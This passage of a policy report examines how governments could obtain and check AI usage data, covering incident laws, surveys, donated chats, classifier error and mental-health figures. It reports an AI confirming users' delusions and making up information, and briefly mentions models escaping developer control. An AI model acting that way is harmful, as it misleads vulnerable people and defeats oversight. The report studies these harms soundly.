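| EU AI Act, Article 72 | None of its own | Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use |
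| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, within 15 days at most; 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents with the most capable models, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Monitoring after release, with no fixed set of statistics |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No public usage figures, but regular summaries of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use |
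| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No regular usage figures |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to measure how their AI systems are used. The CV-screening tool described earlier counts as high-risk, so its provider would have to monitor it throughout its life, partly with data from the employers who use it. But the provider keeps the results unless an authority asks for them. General chatbots are mostly not high-risk, so a ministry would not learn from this monitoring how many teenagers confide in one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

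The code of practice covers the models behind the largest chatbots. It lists privacy-preserving analysis of a model's inputs and outputs as one way to monitor the model, but each company chooses its own methods and looks for severe, large-scale risks. The EU's AI Office also has the legal power to demand documentation and request access to models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos.

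The American state laws are narrower still. California defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong doses would usually fall outside that definition. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The other two states have no such requirement. The auditors could be well placed to check usage figures if a later law required companies to produce them.

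#### Bills in the US Congress

Federal bills could indirectly close part of the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Such a regulator would be an obvious recipient for usage data, but Congress would need to give it clear authority to request it.

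Most bills on AI and jobs would collect data from employers. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. Senator Banks's bill, which would add questions to federal surveys, also relies on employers. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

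Employers know about their job losses and AI companies do not, but employers have to guess whether AI was the cause. A firm might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. Usage data from AI companies would provide a check on these explanations. If employers attributed twice as many translator layoffs to AI as before while the use of AI for translation stayed flat, the Labor Department would have reason to question their explanation.

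#### Keeping the two duties apart

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share "usage trends and statistics" only with governments, because this information is commercially sensitive. Developers would share reports of harm and near-misses with governments, independent experts, and other developers that submit their own reports.

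The separation makes sense because a warning is most useful to people who can fix the same fault, while a rival has no safety reason to see a company's sales by sector. But if only governments receive the usage figures, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. It was an outsider who noticed that half of Facebook's American users were missing from its data. Publishing the totals later would give outsiders some chance to notice errors.

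Kolt and colleagues also list what a government body needs before it receives such data: good information security, technical skill, the power and resources to act, and independence. They suggest that different bodies could receive different information. A statistical agency would probably be secure and independent, but it usually can't order a company to change its product. It is therefore a good recipient for figures that inform many decisions, but a poor one for urgent warnings.

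### Matching the route to the question

A decision-maker can choose a route based on how much the company would lose by answering honestly and how soon the answer would stop being useful. Voluntary figures are often good enough if the company would lose little, but if it would lose a lot, the decision-maker needs a route that doesn't let the company pick the question or control publication. If the answer would be useful for only a few days, the route has to be in place before the decision-maker needs it.

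Suppose a labour ministry wants a quarterly statistic on which occupations' tasks people use AI for. It can start with the similar figures that companies already publish and have little reason to distort. If the ministry finds them useful, it should ask the national statistical agency to collect the same table from every large company, by agreement at first and by law if any company refuses. The agency can protect each company's figures, and a delay of two or three months would do little harm.

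Suppose a health regulator wants to know how many teenagers tell chatbots about suicidal plans, and how often the chatbot directs them to help. Under voluntary reporting, the companies that look hardest for these conversations would find more of them and look worse, so the regulator should use a legal order that sets its own definitions and requires human reviewers to check the figures. If it doesn't yet know which kinds of conversation to count, it could first fund a study like Anthropic's pilot, or ask families to donate chat histories. Donors would not represent all teenagers, but their full conversations could reveal a problem that is missing from descriptions of conversation clusters.

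**An urgent threat.** Suppose criminals discover how to make a popular AI agent send convincing payment requests from hacked email accounts. The company that notices should tell the police or the national cybersecurity agency within hours, because a quarterly table or a six-month study would come too late. The incident laws above usually wouldn't require a report, since ordinary fraud causes no deaths and falls far short of a catastrophe. The agency therefore needs a named contact at each company and an agreed form for warnings, and companies that share warnings in good faith need legal protection. After the first warning, the agency should ask every large AI company how many accounts attempted the same thing in the past week. If only one company has seen it, closing those accounts may be enough, but if all of them have, the agency should warn the banks.

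## Checking whether the figures represent real use

A figure that is accurate for one company's users can still mislead a ministry studying a whole country. OpenAI's ChatGPT datasets, for example, leave out people who use only another company's chatbot, use AI through an employer's account, run an open-weight model on their own machine, or use no AI at all. Surveys, donated conversations and other outside data can show how much these gaps matter.

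### Who and what is missing

How much a gap in the data matters depends on the question. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 study also left out logged-out users and deleted or banned accounts. Leaving out banned accounts would hardly change the share of messages about recipes, but it could make fraud look much rarer than it is, because OpenAI has presumably banned many of the fraudsters it caught.

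Studies of the labour market often keep only work conversations. By the companies' own figures, this filter would drop about 68% of ChatGPT messages and 86% of the interactions in Google's sample. The filtered data suits a labour ministry, but a health ministry using it would miss most of the people who ask about their own illness.

Companies also decide which findings to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports on usage do not mention erotic or pornographic content, so readers cannot tell whether such use is rare or the companies preferred not to discuss it. In its pilot, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies before sharing the data, so the Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), cannot show how common prohibited uses are.

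### Asking workers instead of reading their chats

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 to find out how many workers use AI and for which tasks. In the last round, 62% of respondents used generative AI, and 45% of workers used it for their job. Coauthor David Deming, a Harvard economist, also worked on OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, so the team has experience with both surveys and usage data.

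Each worker named their occupation, and the survey showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation in the O\*NET database. Workers ticked the tasks they perform, then those for which they regularly use AI. Dividing the number of workers who regularly use AI for a task by the number who perform it gives the task's adoption rate. Chat logs cannot provide this rate because they omit people who do the task without AI.

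Adoption was "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no task exceeded 70%. Some workers were also much more likely than others to use AI, whatever the task. A count of conversations can't show this, since a thousand conversations about market research might come from fifty analysts or a thousand.

#### How the survey compares with the logs

Bick and colleagues also calculated the share of all AI-assisted work that falls under each of 332 O\*NET activities, and compared these shares with figures based on chats with ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sources show the same pattern, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. A rank correlation compares only the order of the activities in each source.

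| Sources | Correlation, 332 activities | Rank correlation, 332 activities | Correlation, 9 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

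Bick and colleagues emphasise that all the correlations in the first column are below 0.4. The rank correlations are considerably higher, so the sources match more closely on the ranking of activities than on their shares of use. A few large categories cause most of the mismatch. Editing written materials makes up 15.1% of use in OpenAI's data but 0.1% in the survey, and this activity accounts for half of the squared difference between the two sources.

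Grouping the activities more broadly brings OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures close together but brings Microsoft's little closer. The dates may be part of the reason, since Microsoft's conversations are from 2024 and Anthropic's figures came out in March 2025. OpenAI released newer data on consumers' work in October 2026, which would allow a fairer comparison with the survey.

#### Why so many chats end up as "editing"

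An O\*NET activity often combines an action with its purpose. Only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing written materials as an activity. Many others edit too, but O\*NET includes their editing in a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

A classifier usually has the text of a conversation but not the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a research project, the matching O\*NET task is researching a topic in her field. The classifier may well label the request "Analyze data to identify trends", which is not on O\*NET's list for economics professors. Similarly, Maya's request to make her notice friendlier is labeled as editing, whereas in the survey she might have said that AI helps her direct the café's operations.

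The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey. The error grows if researchers convert activities into occupations, because the conversion counts other people's editing as work by editors. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares calculated this way are probably inaccurate.

The two methods also measure different things. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as a product:

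chats about a task = the task's share of all work × its adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose that editing makes up 10% of all work tasks, people use AI for half of those, and each one done with AI takes four messages. Planning makes up 40% of tasks, people use AI for a quarter of those, and each one done with AI takes one message. Editing then produces twice as many messages as planning (0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2, against 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1), although people use AI for twice as many planning tasks.

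Like the logs, the survey has flaws. Its largest category is "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", which could mean anything from writing a rota to planning a merger. A ministry that wants to know what AI does might learn more from a category like "editing". Bick and colleagues themselves suggest that companies sort chats by basic activities of this kind rather than by O\*NET's detailed tasks.

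#### Where the survey is weaker

The survey relies on memory. It also misses AI that workers don't notice because it is built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. The survey covers only ten tasks per occupation and cannot show what the AI replied.

Samples for single occupations are small even with all four rounds combined, and Bick and colleagues publish rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents. If half of those 20 use AI, the margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points either way. Some results look odd, such as the finding that 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers use generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues suggest this is because such workers have more freedom to decide how they do their jobs, but a few careless or unusual respondents seem at least as likely an explanation, especially since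 respondents are paid to answer online.

The national figures are more reliable. The survey closely matches government statistics on hours, earnings and working from home, and its estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with that of another survey, which sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. A labour ministry could therefore use a survey to estimate how many workers use AI, and company data to see what they do with it.

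### Conversations that people donate or make public

Outsiders need access to conversations to check how a company labelled them. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, lead the AI Observatory, which pools conversations from seven earlier datasets whose users had consented to share them. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Observatory contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

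Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. The Observatory can apply the same method to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which no single company can do with its own records. Guo writes that company reports tended to miss differences between models, and even differences in how people use a single model.

However, the Observatory's own sample is less representative of any one product than the company's, because OpenAI samples its traffic at random, whereas the Observatory depends on people who agreed to take part in research. The Observatory's sample is also so small that a harm occurring in 0.05% of messages would appear in about 43 of its 85,633 exchanges, too few to compare models or countries. And the data end in 2025, before a rapid rise in use. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reports polling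 by the research organisation Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

#### Biases in the public collections

Much of the research outside AI companies relies on a few public collections of conversations. One of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) shows that these users tend to start with adversarial or explicit prompts because they come to test the models. A researcher who treated them as ordinary users would greatly overestimate misuse.

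WildChat, which Anthropic used to test its partners' questions, comes from a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for people who build AI. Its users agreed to have their conversations published, but they are probably more technical than average. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it "a large public-service sample" and warns against reading it as a census of ChatGPT use. The paper also looks for political conversations in other collections. This helps because a pattern that appears in several collections with different biases is less likely to result from the bias of any one collection.

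Some of WildChat's traffic is bulk prompting rather than conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later data, mainly because someone was sending large numbers of prompts from identical templates, for example to translate text, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024. The public version of WildChat also filters out toxic conversations. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that it contains about 3.2 million of the roughly 4.8 million conversations collected.

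*ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had made public through share links. People probably share chats that are funny, impressive or useful to someone else, and seldom share those about private matters such as debt. The mix of products is also uneven. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 94,086 ChatGPT conversations but only 911 from Claude in one version of the data, so an overall percentage would mostly describe ChatGPT use.

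These collections also go out of date quickly. *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat to 244,484 conversations and adds more every week, estimates that public datasets lag behind current use by six to twelve months. It also keeps toxic replies, which makes it more useful for studying harm but no more representative, since its conversations still come only from people who share links.

#### A larger panel at Rutgers

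The best donated data so far may come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults between July 2025 and June 2026. It covers about 140 times as many conversations as the AI Observatory and includes information about who the users are.

Rutgers found that health was the main subject of 10% of conversations. Another Rutgers report from the same month gives 22% because it uses a broader definition. For that report, a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support.

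The panel can help check a survey that relies on memory. Rutgers found that 49% of its participants had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject. If the same were true of the 62% of Americans who use generative AI, about 30% of adults would have used it for health. The figure in KFF's survey was 32%. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, because the sources cover different age groups and products, and people who join such a panel may use ChatGPT more than others do.

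People with the most sensitive conversations have the most reason not to donate them. Fang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that analyses exported chats, and found that privacy worries and the effort of exporting limit what researchers can collect. Donated data may therefore understate emotional reliance, although Rutgers still found a good deal of emotional support.

### Web traffic, routers and business spending

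Other outside data contain no conversations but can show whether a company's figures are moving in a plausible direction. The OECD's web-traffic data, from the analytics company Similarweb, also cover demographic groups. A statistical agency could use such data to see whether one company's users are unusually young, even if the company doesn't publish their ages.

Routers such as OpenRouter let programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account. If a customer switches from Claude to an open-weight model, Anthropic can tell only that the customer has left, while the router's records cover the customer's use of both models. However, router users are mostly developers, so their choices reveal little about the general public.

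Companies that issue business payment cards can count how many of their clients pay for AI and how much they spend. These figures cover some of the business use that consumer datasets leave out, but a payment does not show whether anyone used the subscription.

These sources are better for comparing trends than levels. Suppose a company reports that its British users doubled in a year, while visits to its website from Britain rose by 10% and the number of British firms paying for its chatbot stayed flat. Users may have moved to the phone app, or the company may have started counting people who use the chatbot inside another product. The ministry should ask the company which explanation is right before relying on the figure.

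### Reweighting to match the population

If a ministry knows how a platform's users differ from the population, it can adjust the figures. Suppose 70% of a platform's users are technology workers, and 2% of them let an AI agent make payments without approval. Among the other 30% of users, the rate is 0.5%. The rate for the whole platform is:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 1.55%

If technology workers are only 10% of the population, the ministry can replace the platform's shares with the population's:

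0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.65%

The raw figure would have been more than twice the reweighted one, even though both use the same rate for each group. A larger sample from the same platform would not have helped, because 70% of it would still have been technology workers.

#### Platform measures of occupational exposure

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) apply this idea to measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. They divide an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of American jobs, which gives a ratio of 9.4. For food preparation, the shares are 0.7% and 8.8%, a ratio of 0.08. Dividing each occupation's exposure score by its ratio removes the effect of the occupation's over- or underrepresentation on the platform.

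Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters by estimating the link between exposure and employment several times, changing only the source of the conversation shares. With Anthropic's earliest consumer data, a given increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With its latest consumer data, the fall was 0.22 points, and with its business data, greater exposure was associated with a rise in employment. Reweighting shrank the estimated link by 93% for Anthropic's data and by 42% for Microsoft's, whose users more closely resemble the overall workforce.

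The finding that the results depend on the data source is convincing, and is a good reason not to base a policy on one company's data. Yin and Ogut's correction is less convincing because they treat the 32% as a measure of which occupations use Claude, when it reflects what people ask Claude about rather than their jobs. The correction may therefore remove some real use of AI by people outside technology.

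Yin and Ogut present the raw and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, rather than treating the reweighted estimate as exact. This works only if the tasks that workers bring to a platform distort the results in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. Nobody can check this yet, because no representative source records how workers divide their time between these tasks.

#### What reweighting cannot repair

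The 0.65% above is the rate if everyone uses AI as the platform's users do. If 90% of technology workers use AI but only 50% of other people do, the rate in the whole population is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5%, or about 0.4%. The ministry would need a survey to find out how many people use AI.

Reweighting also assumes that users in each group resemble the people in that group who use other products. Suppose the platform attracts unusually cautious nurses and teachers, and the true rate among all AI users outside technology is 1.5%. The true overall rate would then be 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1.5% = 1.55%. The raw figure would have been correct by chance, and reweighting would have made the estimate less accurate.

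Giving a small group a large weight increases random error. In a sample of 2,000 users, only 600 would work outside technology, and a rate of 0.5% among them would mean three people. One more would raise the raw figure from 1.55% to 1.6%, but the reweighted figure from 0.65% to 0.8%. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that is missing altogether, as under-18s are from OpenAI's public data.

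Reweighting also does not correct for a badly worded question, a classifier's mistakes or the removal of prohibited conversations. It requires the company to know who its users are. A linked survey like Anthropic's can provide users' occupations, but only for those who agree to answer.

### A checklist for a published figure

The questions below apply to almost any usage figure. This section answers them for OpenAI's finding that 32.2% of ChatGPT messages are for work. The answers suggest that the figure is good for tracking how consumers' use of ChatGPT changes over time, but is a poor estimate of how much of a country's AI use is for work.

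| Question | Answer for the 32.2% |
|---|---|
| What does it count? | Messages, not people or conversations |
| What period does it cover? | September 2026, in a monthly series that began in July 2024 |
| Which users and products are missing? | Business accounts, Codex, under-18s, people who opted out of training, and every other company's products |
| How does it define the category? | A model decides whether each message is likely to be part of work, and cannot answer "unclear" |
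| Has anyone checked the labels? | OpenAI compared them with human labels on public conversations for its 2025 study |
| What has the company left out? | The total number of messages, so a falling share could hide growing use |
| Do the users resemble the people the decision concerns? | Not if the decision concerns all workers, since many use AI through their employer |
| Would reweighting help? | Partly, for differences in age or country, but not for missing business use |
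| Does an independent source agree? | Not obviously. In the Rutgers panel, work is the main subject of about one conversation in nine even at its mid-morning peak, but it is only one of 28 subjects, so some work probably falls under others |

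## Estimating the size of a risk

A usage figure that passes these checks shows how many people use AI in a certain way. To estimate how much harm follows, a decision-maker can multiply four terms:

expected harm = people exposed × rate of the risky event per person × extra chance of harm that AI adds × severity

Suppose 2 million people a year ask a chatbot how to invest their savings, and it recommends a fraudulent scheme to 1% of them. Of those 20,000 people, 8% lose money to fraud, compared with 3% of similar people who did not get the recommendation. The difference is 5 percentage points, so the chatbot adds 1,000 victims. If each loses £2,000 on average, the expected harm is £2 million a year.

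Usage data can show how many people asked and what share received the recommendation, although someone has to check which schemes are fraudulent. Estimating the extra chance of harm requires comparing people who got the recommendation with people who didn't, using data that might come from a trial or from crime or health records. Those records can also show how severe the harm was. Where they don't exist, the decision-maker has to rely on expert judgement.

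The extra chance can also be negative. If the chatbot talks more people out of fraudulent schemes than into them, it prevents harm, even though the logs contain thousands of bad recommendations.

### Correcting for classifier error

The rate of the risky event usually comes from a classifier, which misses some cases and wrongly flags others. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share therefore mixes true cases with false alarms:

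flagged share = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.30% of conversations, or 3,000 in every million.

| Specificity | False alarms per million conversations | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
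| 100% | 0 | 0.375% |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 99.8% | About 2,000 | 0.125% |
| 99.7% | 3,000 | 0 |

Lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% halves the estimate from 0.25% to 0.125%, again because there are so many harmless conversations that the classifier could wrongly flag. If the classifier had flagged 30% of conversations instead, the same change would only lower the estimate from 37.4% to 37.3%. In the first case, sensitivity matters less than specificity. With specificity at 99.9%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate from 0.25% to 0.33%.

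Specificity is hard to measure this precisely. Reviewers who checked 1,000 harmless conversations would expect one false alarm at 99.9% and two at 99.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would do better to read the flagged conversations, of which about two thirds would be true cases at 99.9% but only one third at 99.8%. Reading 200 would be enough to tell which is right. If two thirds are true cases, then correctly flagged conversations make up 0.20% of all conversations, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% again gives a prevalence of 0.25%.

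The sensitivity is harder to check, because only about one in 2,000 of the unflagged conversations would be a missed case. A company can find missed cases more easily by running a second, looser classifier and having reviewers read the conversations that only the second one flags, though cases that both classifiers miss would still go uncounted.

### When a search finds nothing

Some harms are so rare that a random sample may contain none. If p is the true rate, the chance of finding no cases in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case.

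Each group in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers received results from about 250,000 conversations. If a sample of that size contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 12,000 cases. If the classifier detects only 80% of cases, the upper limit rises to 15 per million. Lowering the limit to one per million would take 3 million conversations with no cases found and a classifier that detects every case.

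The rule also assumes that somebody checked every conversation in the sample. A list of clusters that doesn't mention a harm is weaker evidence, because the company may have found several cases but left them out for falling below its minimum group size.

A company can also search all its traffic for suspicious conversations and have people read them. The number of confirmed cases gives a minimum for the total, and a random sample gives a maximum. For something like help with making a weapon, a regulator might learn that there were between 40 and 12,000 cases in a billion conversations, which is a wide range but much more informative than "none found".

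### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are probably the best-known figures on how common possible harms from chatbots are. They cover suicidal planning, psychosis and emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users | People, at 1 billion |
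|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column is only a rough update. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February but gave no new shares. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put them at more than a billion by September. The shares may have changed since 2025, because the models and users have, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved.

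The rows also overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Based on the published shares, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed both signs, to 2.4 million, if nobody showed both.

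Turning a weekly figure into a yearly one is even harder. The number of people showing signs of suicidal planning over a year would be 1.2 million if they were the same people every week, but about 62 million if they were different people each week. The difference matters for estimating harm, since *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that some risks only become visible over many conversations. A single mention of depressive thoughts may mean much less than a pattern that builds up over months.

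#### How many could be false alarms

OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough true cases, but its announcement gives no error rates. Suppose the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning is the uncorrected share of users flagged, and sensitivity is 80%. The true number would then be about 1.4 million people a week if specificity is 99.99%, but about 500,000 if it is 99.9%.

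False alarms can also inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. Suppose each user sends 40 messages a week, the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000 as a sign of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI counts anyone with at least one flagged message. False alarms would then make up a tenth of the flagged messages, but they would come from 0.04% of users, which is more than half of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. People in crisis probably send many such messages each, so they account for a larger share of the flagged messages than of the flagged users.

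The figures still make it likely that hundreds of thousands of people a week write to ChatGPT in ways that suggest a suicidal crisis. That estimate is useful to someone planning a crisis line, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, because OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots. People who were already isolated may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so emotional reliance may not be an effect of the product either, though it sounds more like one.

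OpenAI also estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Without the starting rate, a regulator can't tell how many remained. A fall from 20% to 7% would leave 70,000 such responses per million, and a fall from 2% to 0.7% would leave 7,000.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic has looked for a less obvious harm, disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. A conversation rarely shows what someone truly values or what they do afterwards, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

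It used the system that Tamkin and colleagues had described, on a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- **Reality distortion** is severe if Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or makes up information.
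- **Value judgement distortion** is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude.
- **Action distortion** is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of their life.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development.

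Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users did something they later regretted, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers consider these figures likely minimums, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

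#### How far to trust the rates

Anthropic's 0.076% is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, even though the numbers are close. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and mostly describes what Claude said, while OpenAI's is a share of weekly users and describes the user's state.

Anthropic's validation was also too small for such rare events. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales in the study, which include vulnerability and attachment. The model chose the same level in 74% of the 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%. Confusing "moderate" with "severe" hardly matters for a general impression, but it could change the estimated severe rate severalfold. Even if the model had made no false alarms in 50 conversations, a false-alarm rate of up to 6% would still be possible under the rule for rare events.

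The initial filter limits false alarms, because only the 110,233 conversations that passed it could be rated severe. But 0.076% of the full sample is only about 1,140 conversations. If the larger model wrongly gave a severe rating to just 1% of the conversations that passed the filter, those errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140. In a separate test, the filter also wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

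Some errors are visible in the results. The scale for treating Claude as an authority was meant to find users who submit to it, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Their confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for adopted false beliefs, account only for sampling error.

The difference between subjects is more convincing than any single rate, because a false-alarm rate below 1% in every subject could not produce the 8% for relationships. A regulator could reasonably conclude that it should study relationship advice before it studies coding. As an illustration, the study calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The regulator should be more careful with this figure because, as Sharma and colleagues point out,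 other companies' models and users differ from Anthropic's.

The study also doesn't show that Claude caused harm. Someone who thinks their family is spying on them may have believed it for years before talking to Claude. Even a person who regrets sending a message Claude wrote might have sent a worse one without Claude's help. The expressions of regret are the closest thing the study has to evidence of an effect, but they come only from people who blamed the message and told Claude so.

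### Linking use to outcomes

Stein and colleagues expect that researchers could infer what AI causes by combining usage data with economic indicators and surveys of the people affected. The researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without AI. Users' ratings are a poor guide to harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

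A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure the extra chance of harm. Researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot, or to a particular version of it, and compare how the groups fare. Mitchell and colleagues describe several such trials lasting three to twelve weeks, including one that measured loneliness and time spent with other people. They note that participants drop out, that volunteers differ from other users, and that people who know they are being watched may chat differently. Two trials cited by Sharma and colleagues found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI.

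Doubts about a study's quality can delay a safeguard. In March 2025, an MIT lab and OpenAI published troubling findings about heavy ChatGPT users, and safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, some employees considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months.

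A trial would have to be very large to detect severe harms. Suppose a chatbot doubles the yearly risk of a suicide attempt from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. So they also need methods that use data from outside trials.

#### Comparing regions and periods

A health ministry could compare regions where chatbot use grew quickly with regions where it grew slowly. Suppose medicine poisonings rose from 100 to 112 per million people in the first group and from 90 to 96 in the second, so the increase was 6 per million larger in the first. If the share of people using chatbots grew by 20 percentage points more there, that would be 30 extra poisonings per million new users.

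The calculation assumes that poisonings would otherwise have risen equally in both groups of regions. That would be wrong if the fast-growing regions were also the first to get a new painkiller, or if their hospitals started recording poisonings more thoroughly. Data from several earlier years can show whether poisonings used to rise and fall together in the two groups. But regional totals can't show whether the people poisoned had used a chatbot.

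Comparing a whole country before and after chatbots became popular is weaker still, since it has no second group to show what else changed.

#### Staggered product changes

Companies often introduce a feature to some users before others, which creates a comparison group. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that began rolling out in May. Adults can name a friend or relative, and OpenAI may notify that person if its software and a trained reviewer detect a serious risk of self-harm.

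If a feature that lets users name a contact launched in some countries three months before others, a health agency could compare hospital admissions for self-harm during those months. It should compare everyone who could use the feature with everyone who couldn't yet, because people who choose to name a contact probably have more support than those who don't, and comparing those two groups would make the feature look better than it is. But if only 5% of users name a contact, the average effect across all users will be only a twentieth of the effect on those who do, and may be too small to detect.

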